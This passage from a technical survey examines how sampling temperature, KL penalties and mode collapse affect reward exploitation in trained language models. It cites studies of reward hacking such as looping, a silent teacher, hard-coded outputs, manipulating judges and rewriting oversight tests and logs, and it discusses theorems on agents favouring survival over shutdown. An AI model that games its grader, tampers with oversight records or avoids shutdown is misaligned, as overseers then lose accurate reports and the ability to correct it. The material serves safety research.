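If the designers can undo each exploit, then at a risk of 0.0001 per decision they lose about one decision in 10,000, however long the agent runs. If the first exploit ends all useful work, the agent loses on average 37% of its useful decisions in a task of 10,000 and 90% in a task of 100,000. A maximizer would lose all of them, because it takes the exploit as soon as it is available. So sampling delays irreversible harm, but the delay helps much only if the task is short or someone fixes the reward in time.

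Longer tasks therefore call for higher temperatures. With one exploit among a million ordinary actions, keeping the lifetime risk to 1% limits βΔ to 9.2 for a single decision, 4.6 for 100 decisions, and 0 for 10,000. At 10,000 decisions, sampling from the base distribution already carries a 1% risk.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how such risks build up in chat models. Five models answered 313 harmful requests, first by always choosing the most probable token and then by sampling 10,000 answers per request at a token temperature of 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% in the second. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and a single false alarm among 10,000 answers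 is enough to count a request as harmfully answered, so the second figures may be somewhat too high.

Here the maximizer is usually safer, because the most probable answer to a harmful request is a refusal and the harmful answers are in the tail. However, it maximizes the model's own probability, not a misspecified reward. The maximizer also gives the same answer each time a request is repeated, so it fails either always or never, while a sampler with any chance of failing will eventually fail.

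Risks usually differ between decisions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the overall risk of a behavior as 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is its probability on query i. Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest pᵢ. They fitted a trend to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For a Gibbs sampler with a fixed β, the riskiest decisions are likely to be those where the reward model's scores vary most.

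Measuring a very small risk directly takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate risks of around 0.0001. They found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that another wording is safe.

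### Harm that takes several steps

When decisions don't affect each other and their harms add up, a cap M on the density ratio limits total harm to M times what the base distribution would cause. If the agent applies the cap to each step separately, the harm from a multi-step exploit can exceed this limit. Suppose an exploit requires six unusual moves in a row, each with a base probability of 0.01. The base distribution produces the whole sequence with probability 10⁻¹². If the agent draws each move from the top tenth of available moves, it can raise each move's probability tenfold and the sequence's probability a millionfold, to 10⁻⁶. Drawing a whole plan from the top tenth of plans instead raises the sequence's probability at most tenfold.

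*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows how to quantilize over policies for decision problems with finitely many states. The reward contains an unknown penalty, which represents unforeseen harm. The resulting policy needs no memory of past states or actions, and the post gives an algorithm that finds it in polynomial time.

### The soft Bellman equation

A Gibbs sampler can also treat a long task in more than one way. It can give each whole trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(β × total reward). Or it can choose one action at a time, using an estimate of the reward still to come. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains when the two agree. With a general base distribution and inverse temperature, the equations for choosing step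 by step are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(β Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here s is the current state and s′ is the next one. Q is the value of an action, V is the value of a state, and the sum is over actions. The first two lines form the soft Bellman equation, which a program solves backwards from the end of the task. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a maximizer, has the largest Q in place of the logarithm. V approaches the largest Q as β grows, and the average of Q under the base distribution as β goes to zero.

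If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state s′, then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory cancels the V terms between successive steps, leaving the base probability times exp(β × total reward), divided by a constant. Sampling actions one step at a time therefore gives exactly the Gibbs distribution over trajectories.

### Optimism about luck

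When outcomes are partly random, the two methods no longer agree. Reweighting whole trajectories also reweights the chance events in them, as if the agent could choose its luck. Levine shows that the value of an action then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(β V(s′))]

A single very good outcome can dominate this average even if it is unlikely and the other outcomes are terrible.

Suppose an agent at β = 1 chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise, and the base distribution gives both options equal probability. The gamble has an average reward of −9.8. Under the trajectory formula, its value is log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × e⁻¹⁰), or 5.4, so the agent gambles 98.8% of the time. Under the soft Bellman equation, its value is the average, −9.8, so the agent gambles about once in 49,000 decisions.

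Levine's correction holds the probabilities of chance events fixed and lets the agent change only its own actions, which leads back to the soft Bellman equation. A program that writes a text by itself doesn't need the correction, because each token it chooses has a deterministic effect on the text. The correction is needed when a program simulates whole conversations, including the user's replies, and reweights them by reward. Otherwise the program will favor opening messages that get a high reward only if the user responds in an unlikely way. With a misspecified reward, those messages could include exploits that seldom work.

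The correction also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticizes the use of Levine's approach for learning to control an unknown system, and favors a modified version, K-learning, which is related to Thompson sampling.

### When room for error outweighs reward

Even the corrected agent can make a poor choice early in a task because it expects to act randomly later. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with β = 1 and a correct reward. At the first step, half of the possible actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, the 10% of actions nearest the center earn 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

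A maximizer goes to the good state and gets a reward of 1. For a Gibbs sampler with a uniform base distribution, having to aim at a tenth of the actions lowers the good state's value by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to 1 − 2.3 = −1.3. The bad state's value stays at −1, because any action will do there. With the discount that Zhang and colleagues apply to later rewards, the exact sampler goes to the bad state 57% of the time. Their trained agent could represent only one peak at the first step, and it went to the bad state almost every time. The exact sampler goes to the good state more often than the bad one once β exceeds (ln 10)/2, or about 1.15.

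The paper proves that designers cannot rule this problem out in general. Any decision problem with continuous actions can be given extra states that leave the best policy as good as before but make the policy that is optimal with an entropy bonus as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. The proof shows that such problems exist, and the experiments look for the same effect in more natural problems.

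Soft actor-critic, trained with an entropy bonus equivalent to β = 5, was worse at steering a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot than PPO, a common algorithm run without an entropy bonus. It did better on three other tasks, including getting around a wall that PPO got stuck in front of. Because the two algorithms differ in more than the bonus, a more informative test is one that modified soft actor-critic to ignore the bonus wherever it greatly changed the estimated values. This mostly corrected the algorithm's mistakes with the vehicle and the quadrotor.

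For tasks that need precision, a high temperature therefore lowers true utility even when the reward is correct. This gives designers a good reason to reduce the temperature, but on long tasks even a small increase in the inverse temperature β can give an exploit a non-negligible probability.

### A reward loop

Suppose an agent can enter a loop at the start of a task, such as repeating a phrase that the reward model likes. The base policy enters the loop with probability 0.000001 and then stays in it with probability 0.95 at each step. The loop pays 0.1 more per step than ordinary behavior does, and β = 1. Under the Gibbs distribution over trajectories, the odds of looping for all T steps against behaving ordinarily are

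0.000001 × (0.95 × e^0.1)^T

The factor in parentheses is 1.05, so the odds grow by about 5% per step. The odds are 0.00013 at 100 steps and 0.017 at 200 steps. They reach 1 near 284 steps and about 290 at 400 steps. Counting the runs that enter the loop but leave before the end roughly doubles these odds.

In general, let p be the base probability of entering, s the probability of staying at each step, and g the extra reward per step. The logarithm of the odds is

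ln p + T (βg + ln s)

Staying costs −ln s nats per step, or 0.051 here. If βg is larger than this cost, looping becomes more likely as the task gets longer, and it draws level with ordinary behavior after

T* = ln(1/p) / (βg + ln s)

If βg is smaller, looping becomes less likely as length increases. In the example, the threshold is β = 0.51. The loop never takes over at β = 0.5, but it takes over after about 1,600 steps at β = 0.6 and after 93 at β = 2. Making the loop harder to enter only postpones the takeover. Lowering p from one in a million to one in a trillion would double T*.

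The agent's probability of entering depends on how far ahead it looks and what it assumes about its later behavior. In a 200-step task at β = 1, three ways of scoring the first action give very different results.

| Score for the first action | Extra score for entering | Chance of entering |
|---|---|---|
| Next reward only | 0.1 | 0.0001% |
| Soft Bellman value | 10.4 | 3.3% |
| Total reward if the agent maximizes afterwards | 20 | 99.8% |

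The agent in the last row applies the Gibbs formula to the values a maximizer would use, as the old exploration rule in reinforcement learning often does. Those values omit the penalty of 0.051 nats for each step in the loop, so the agent gives the loop far more weight than the Gibbs distribution over trajectories does. Sampling each action at a fixed β can thus be much riskier than sampling whole trajectories at the same β.

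Discounting later rewards limits how far ahead the agent looks. With a 1% discount per step, the loop is worth about 4.9 under the soft Bellman equation however long the task is, and the agent enters it about once in 7,400 tasks. With a 0.1% discount, the loop is worth nearly 49 and the agent almost always enters it.

### Paying once for a change of behavior

A staying probability of 0.95 is modest for a language model, because a repeated pattern soon becomes the most likely continuation. If s rises to 0.999, each step of staying lowers the sequence's log-probability by only 0.001 nats, and the dividing value of β in the example falls from 0.51 to 0.01.

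In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in training. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral playing the student. The agent earned a reward for every student reply, with higher rewards for replies that sounded more positive. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

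With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and a silent exchange left room for many replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, with moderate success. A language model preferred the base policy's transcripts to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

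When the conversations were made longer with the same total KL budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence over a conversation. These results come from only six training runs, since they discarded a seventh in which the agent learned too little. But the best policy for an average KL budget follows the soft Bellman equation at some β, so a well-trained Gibbs sampler would have the same incentive to incur the divergence once and then repeat the same choice.

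They also prove a theorem about an idealized base policy, one that predicts what trusted people will do by weighing every computable hypothesis and favoring those with short programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the people behave, and pick a simple event that has never happened.
2. Build a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event happens, and afterwards pursues the highest possible reward.
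3. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the first one's probability.
4. No data from before the event can lower this ratio, because both hypotheses predict the same behavior until then.

The base policy therefore gives reward-seeking after the event a probability of about one in a million, so an agent can adopt it permanently while diverging from the base policy by a total of about 14 nats. That total doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, or on whether the people would ever act that way. More training data helps only by using up the simple events, which happens extremely slowly. Real language models are not predictors of this kind, and the silent teacher confirms only one part of the argument, that an agent can redirect its base policy to a simple pattern with little divergence.

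As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. An action that the trusted people would never take then very probably has zero base probability, and no value of β can raise it. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy efficiently.

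### Retargetability and power-seeking

On a long task, an agent may also gain from staying in operation and keeping its options open, whatever its reward is. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, ask whether only maximizers have this tendency. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can either die to a ghost immediately or survive and get a cherry or an apple. They assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every possible order and apply the Gibbs rule at temperature 1 with a uniform base distribution.

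| Cherry | Apple | Ghost | Chance of a fruit | Chance of the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The agent probably survives in four of the six cases, the same four in which a maximizer survives. Survival is more common because each case that favors death corresponds to two that favor survival. When the agent prefers the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's makes it prefer the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes it prefer the apple. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable when changing its utilities redirects its choices in this way.

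Their theorem shows that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, the agent favors the larger set under at least n times as many permutations of the utilities as it favors the smaller, at any temperature. They connect this result with power-seeking because staying in operation usually leaves more outcomes available than shutting down does. The theorem also holds for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, for best-of-n, and even for agents that minimize utility.

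The theorem counts permutations without measuring how strongly the agent prefers one set. At β = 0.01, Pac-Man favors survival in all six cases, but only with a probability of 65% to 68%, mainly because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. The temperature changes how closely the choice depends on the utilities, but the chance of survival averaged over the six cases is exactly two thirds at every temperature. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a sampler to seek power either more or less than a maximizer.

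A base distribution that favors the smaller set can reverse the result, because the agent's choices then depend on the base probabilities as well as on utility. Suppose the base gives a probability of 0.98 to the ghost, which represents accepting shutdown, and 0.01 to each fruit. At β = 0.1, the agent favors shutdown in all six cases. It favors survival in two cases at β = 0.5 and in four at β = 1, as it did with the uniform base. A trusted base distribution can therefore counteract the tendency, but only at a high enough temperature (low β).

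Applying the theorem to trained agents requires further assumptions. Designers don't pick rewards at random from all the permutations, and Turner and Tadepalli note that an agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on. An agent must also be capable enough to reach the larger set of outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game, far more outcomes are available outside the first room than inside it, but an early deep learning agent never left that room under any of the rewards they considered, so changing its reward could not redirect it there. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, but they describe the further inference that real agents will seek power as speculation.

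## Networks trained to match a Gibbs distribution

Training with a KL penalty moves a language model's output distribution towards a Gibbs distribution. When the model answers, it samples from whatever distribution it has learned rather than computing the Gibbs distribution. The learned distribution often has much less variety than the base model's. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, where a mode is a group of similar outputs with high probability. A model that has collapsed on a question will exploit the grader on it almost every time or almost never.

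A network can collapse onto one mode for two different reasons. The Gibbs distribution may itself put nearly all its probability on that mode, in which case even a perfectly trained network would collapse. Or the distribution may be spread over several modes, and the network fails to match it.

### A target with one mode

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the Gibbs distribution multiplies the base odds between two answers by exp(β × the reward gap). They describe a penalty coefficient of 0.001 as common, which means β = 1000. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better-scoring one then becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. An exploit that scores 0.1 above every ordinary answer would therefore have most of the probability under the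 target distribution unless its base probability were below about e⁻¹⁰⁰. At β = 10, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every action with nonzero base probability keeps a nonzero probability in the Gibbs distribution. The premise is correct, but an answer with probability 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

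When a better-scoring answer b is rarer than a under the base model, the two tie at

β = ln(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) / (r(b) − r(a))

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two good modes. The modes had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so by the formula they should be equally likely at β = 7.6. The trained policy switched from the common mode to the rare one between β = 6.7 and β = 10.

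If the rewards are equal, β drops out of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and they keep their base odds however weak the penalty is. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a single answer, in most cases 1, which the base model already preferred. The target distribution would have kept both answers at their original odds, so it explains the preference for 1 but not the loss of 2, which must have come from the training itself.

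Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target so that all answers scoring above a chosen threshold have equal probability. It picks one high-scoring answer z as an anchor and gives every answer y above the threshold the reward r(z) + (1/β) ln(π₀(z)/π₀(y)).

With a flawed reward, this has mixed effects. Suppose the threshold in the boat example is a reward of 2, so that the fast lap and circling become equally likely. At β = 2, the chance of circling falls from 64.6% to 31.0%, because its extra reward no longer counts. At β = 1, it rises from 4.5% to 18.7%, because its low base probability no longer counts either. The mean true utility with the threshold is 1.00 at both values of β, below the base distribution's 1.10. MARA would do much better if there were thousands of good answers above the threshold and only one exploit.

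### The two directions of KL divergence

Maximizing the penalized reward J is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π*), where π is the network's distribution and π* is the Gibbs distribution. This direction, called reverse KL, averages over the network's outputs, so it heavily penalizes outputs that are very unlikely under π* but only lightly penalizes the network for never producing good outputs.

Suppose the target splits its probability evenly between two modes. A network that drops one mode and matches the other has a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A network that keeps both, but produces nonsense 10% of the time because it can't separate them cleanly, has a reverse KL of about 1.7 nats if the target gives the nonsense a total probability of one in a billion. Minimizing reverse KL therefore favors the network that dropped a mode. Forward KL, KL(π*‖π), would be infinite for that network because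 it averages over the target's outputs, including those the network never produces.

Several 2026 papers attribute the loss of variety in models trained on reasoning tasks to reverse KL, including *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues), *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues) and *The Choice of Divergence*. GX-Chen and colleagues counter that a network flexible enough to match the target reaches it with either forward or reverse KL, so the choice matters only when the network can't match the target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits reverse KL with preserving earlier knowledge, because training can move one mode towards the target and leave the others unchanged.

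Some developers use forward KL for the penalty itself, charging for KL(π₀‖π) in place of KL(π‖π₀). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then no longer a Gibbs distribution. It is

π(a) = π₀(a) / (β (Λ − r(a)))

where the constant Λ lies above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. As a reward approaches Λ, its weight grows without limit. For the boat at β = 1, this formula gives circling a probability of 74%, compared with 4.5% under the Gibbs distribution. Even at the best β, mean true utility reaches only 1.12, against 1.18 for the Gibbs sampler. The forward penalty charges for abandoning ordinary behavior and hardly notices a new behavior that the base model almost never shows.

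*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the same blind spot. Its base distribution is a bell curve, and the policy puts 5% of its outputs into an invented mode six standard deviations away. The rest of the outputs have a harmless shift of 0.3 standard deviations. Adding the invented mode to this shift raises reverse KL from 0.04 to 0.75 nats, but forward KL only from 0.04 to 0.09. Moving the mode further out increases reverse KL and leaves forward KL almost unchanged. So reverse KL, which researchers blame for lost variety, is also better than forward KL at detecting exploits far from ordinary behavior.

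### A network that cannot represent its target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with the capped rewards discussed earlier, a large β brings the Gibbs distribution close to the base model restricted to the top-scoring answers, here the correct ones, so it does not collapse. If the base model is right 10% of the time, β = 4.4 is enough to make the Gibbs distribution right 90% of the time.

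A network may be unable to produce the Gibbs distribution it is trained to match. Dymetman's example has 27 possible sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, with no direct access to the first. It can still guarantee a correct sequence by always producing the same correct one. Dymetman trained the policy at several values of β, using exact gradients, which have no sampling noise.

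| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The base model restricted to correct answers has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. The policy that best covers this restricted distribution, as measured by forward KL, is correct only 39% of the time. Collapsing onto one of 27 sequences produces a divergence of roughly 3.3 nats from the base. At β = 10, this is a penalty of 0.33 in units of reward, while the share of correct answers rises by about 0.6. The collapsed policy therefore scores higher on the penalized objective.

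At β = 5, the surviving sequences are those a policy can write by copying the previous token. If large models collapse in the same way, they will favor answers that are simple to produce, and exploits such as a fixed phrase or a hard-coded output are often simple. Suppose 1% of the answers that a grader accepts are such exploits. An exact Gibbs sampler at large β would exploit the grader 1% of the time, but a network that collapses onto simple answers might exploit it every time.

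Dymetman also trained a policy that conditions on both earlier tokens and so can represent the target exactly. It still collapsed at large β, because the early gradient pushed it towards a single sequence before it could approach the target. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the result at a low temperature depends on how that temperature is reached, as it does in annealing.

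### Common answers get larger updates

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the model that stopped writing 2. They treat each final outcome as one option whose probability training adjusts directly. Without a KL penalty, gradient ascent on the expected reward changes the odds between outcomes i and j at the rate

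d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

where A is an outcome's reward minus the current average. If two correct answers have the same reward, their A values are equal, but the more common one gets the larger update.

Suppose a model initially gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers the other half of the time. Solving the equation for these numbers shows that the odds of the first correct answer over the second grow from 1.5 to about 4.8 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%. The odds continue to grow after that, but slowly.

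Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes that objective. In their simplified setting, the penalized objective has a single best policy, the Gibbs distribution, and training moves the odds back toward that distribution whenever they differ from it. Their theorem therefore applies to training without a penalty, or with a penalty too weak to matter during the run.

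Both conditions are common in practice. DAPO, a widely used training recipe, has no KL penalty. It is a variant of GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. This rescaling moves training further from the Gibbs distribution of the original reward. If one answer in a group of eight is an exploit and the other seven have equal rewards, the exploit's standardized score is 2.65 whether it beat the others by 0.1 or by 100,000, so a tiny reward error affects training as much as an enormous one.

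### Collapse late in training

Training can appear to work for a long time before it fails. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose and then dropped abruptly under all five.

They attribute the drop to a loss of strategies. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if training on one makes the other more likely and training on other solutions affects both similarly. On a set of mathematics problems, these strategies largely matched solution methods that people would recognize. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on step size and answer length, GRPO and two related training methods very probably concentrate on a single strategy per question. They also prove that a model needs a minimum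 number of usable strategies to stay accurate. Training eventually leaves the model with fewer than this minimum, and accuracy collapses.

A third theorem covers KL penalties and yields essentially the same concentrated target that GX-Chen and colleagues describe. For example, if the best strategy has a base probability of 25%, the Gibbs distribution gives it 99% once β times its lead in reward reaches 5.7. At β = 1000, a lead of 0.006 is enough. Huang, Xu and Li instead propose prompting the model with several solution methods for each question and keeping progress balanced across the methods. This raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines.

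In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty can prevent an imminent decline in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME problems peaked, then continued training with a penalty for moving away from the peak model. They averaged accuracy over 32 sampled answers per question. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 (β from 1000 down to 10, in standardized reward) only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

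After 100 steps, stronger penalties had greatly reduced the reverse KL from the peak model, but the forward KL remained much higher. The policy's answers were likely under the peak model, but they covered only some of that model's likely answers. Adding one correct answer from the peak model to each training group stabilized training.

The reward in these experiments was correctness on both training and test questions, so the grader was not flawed. The models learned shortcuts that worked on the training questions and failed on new ones. A small KL divergence did not prevent this, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to work better against shortcuts that exploit a flawed grader.

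### When the grader makes mistakes

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training with a grader that makes mistakes. It describes the grader by its margin, the chance that it accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In the paper's equations for GRPO without a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers falls to zero if the margin is positive and rises to 100% if it is negative. Even with a positive margin, the correct answers lose variety and concentrate on the kind that was most common at the start.

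They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems and flipped the grader's verdicts at random. The original model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the training problems, the results were:

| Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Margin | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
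| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

With a KL penalty of any strength, the total share of wrong answers is instead predicted to settle between 0% and 100%, where the pull of the reward balances that of the base model. Rad and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, since their experiments used no KL penalty. The result does not cover variety among the correct answers.

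The KL penalty guarantees that the model still gives some correct answers, but they can be rare. Suppose the base model is wrong half the time, the margin is negative, and the spread of the rewards stays constant. If the two pulls have equal coefficients, the model ends up wrong 56% of the time. With a KL coefficient one tenth as large, it is wrong 82% of the time, and with one a thousandth as large, 99.5%.

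Random errors are also easier to tolerate than exploits. A grader might accept 90% of correct answers and reject every wrong answer except one, which it always accepts. Its margin is large at first because the base model rarely gives that wrong answer. But training removes the other wrong answers, and the margin between the correct answers and the exploit is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Rad and colleagues allow for a margin that changes during training, but their experiments kept the error rates fixed. Their finding that a positive margin leads to good results therefore does not cover a grader with a consistent weakness.

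### Training for reward-proportional sampling

Another way to keep variety is to make an outcome's probability proportional to its reward rather than to the exponential of its reward. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) do this for objects built step by step, such as molecules. Training treats probability as a flow through the partly built objects, where the flow into each partial object has to equal the flow out, and the flow into each finished object has to be proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues describe FlowRL, a 2025 method, as adapting such flow-matching objectives to reinforcement learning.

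Their own method, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. This cancels the advantage of common outcomes, and the policy settles where

pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ

In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears among the sampled answers. When the answers are long texts that never repeat exactly, they all have the same frequency, so the method needs a way to group texts into outcomes.

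Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on a grid with four equally good regions. Inverse probability scaling found all four, while GRPO and FlowRL both concentrated on one, even with a bonus for randomness. The distance from the reward-proportional target was 0.003 for inverse probability scaling and 0.028 for the other two. In four dimensions the difference was smaller, with inverse probability scaling at 0.00037 against 0.00052.

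In the earlier example of a million sentences and one bad one, a sampler that chooses sentences in proportion to their reward would behave almost exactly like the chi-squared policy at β = 0.02, because both use weights that grow linearly with reward. It would do much better there than a Gibbs sampler can. It loses this advantage if the reward it receives is exp(βr), because sampling in proportion to exp(βr) is Gibbs sampling from a uniform base.

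The boat example gives the opposite result. With rewards of 1, 2 and 5 for the three outcomes, where 5 is for circling, an agent that samples outcomes in proportion to reward circles 62.5% of the time, because the rule ignores the low base probability of circling. Inverse probability scaling would also help the agent discover circling sooner. If circling appears once in a group of eight samples and the ordinary lap seven times, the method multiplies the reward for circling by 8 and the reward for the lap by 8/7. The agent's probabilities also depend on the zero point of the reward. Adding 10 to all three rewards would cut the chance of circling to 39.5% but would leave a Gibbs sampler unchanged.

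The grid test treats the given reward as correct, so it can't show any of this. Two tests of related methods involve imperfect rewards, though neither method samples in proportion to reward. In the first, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with one reward model and scored it with another. Ordinary training without MARA reached 15.56 on the training reward and 1.28 on the other model's scale. MARA reached 15.42 and 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty, and 15.33 and 1.60 with a forward KL penalty. MARA therefore scored slightly lower on the training reward and higher on the other model. The standard errors are about 0.1, so only the gain with the forward penalty is clearly larger than the noise.

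In the second, He and colleagues trained image generators on rewards known to be exploitable. Their method gives extra weight to high-scoring images that differ from the rest of the group. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rank under the proxy most exceeds their average rank under two other reward models, so an image that all three models score too highly would not be penalized. The researchers report less reward hacking and more variety than with ordinary training. Because the method combines a variety bonus with a check on the reward, the result does not show that variety alone would have protected the model.

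### Temperature per token and temperature over behaviors

Users often control a trained model's randomness through its token temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes at every step. This gives a different distribution from raising the probabilities of whole answers to the same power and renormalizing once. The constant that makes the next token's probabilities add up to one depends on the text so far, so these constants do not cancel between different answers.

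For example, suppose a model asked to write a program begins with an honest plan 60% of the time and a plan to hard-code the expected output 40% of the time. The honest plan has ten equally likely wordings, each with an overall probability of 6%, while the hard-coding plan has one wording with a probability of 40%. The table gives the probability of the honest plan.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
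|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature applied per token | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| Temperature applied to whole answers | 18% | 60% | 79% |

Lowering the temperature makes the honest plan more likely under per-token sampling, but much less likely under sampling over whole answers. Per-token sampling at a lower temperature favors the more likely of the two opening words, regardless of how many ways each plan can continue. Over whole answers, a lower temperature favors the hard-coded program because it is the single most likely text. A user therefore can't infer from a result about Gibbs sampling over behaviors whether to raise or lower the token temperature.

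Token temperature also mostly changes the wording. Rad and colleagues note that sampling at a nonzero temperature produces many different texts, which typically fall into a few reasoning modes. If training has made an exploit 99.9% likely at the word that decides the plan, sampling at T = 1 will produce about a thousand differently worded exploits for each honest attempt.

Raising T does not easily undo this. At T = 2, the probability of the honest alternative at that word rises from 0.1% to 3.1%, assuming the two plans are the only options. But if the answer has 200 other words, each with one wrong alternative at 0.1%, the probability of each wrong alternative also rises to 3.1%, and the chance of getting all 200 words right falls from 82% to 0.2%. Restoring variety in what the model tries to do requires a change in training or a procedure that reweights whole answers.

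### Measuring exploitation in sampled models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what they target. A model may pad its answers with surface features that graders like, such as length or flattery. It may also reach accepted answers through made-up reasoning, manipulate the judge that scores it, or rewrite the tests and logs people use to oversee it. An exploitation rate depends heavily on which of these the evaluators count.

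The benefit of repeated sampling depends on how an agent's exploits are spread across tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, at token temperature 1, and exploits the grader in 30 of them. It may have a 30% chance of doing so on every task, or it may always do so on 30 tasks and never on the other 70. With five attempts per task, it would make at least one honest attempt on an expected 99.8% of the tasks in the first case, but only 70% in the second. Mode collapse makes the second case more likely, and drawing more samples then gives little protection. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by running each task several times and reporting a rate for each task.

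## Experiments that compare sampling with picking the highest score

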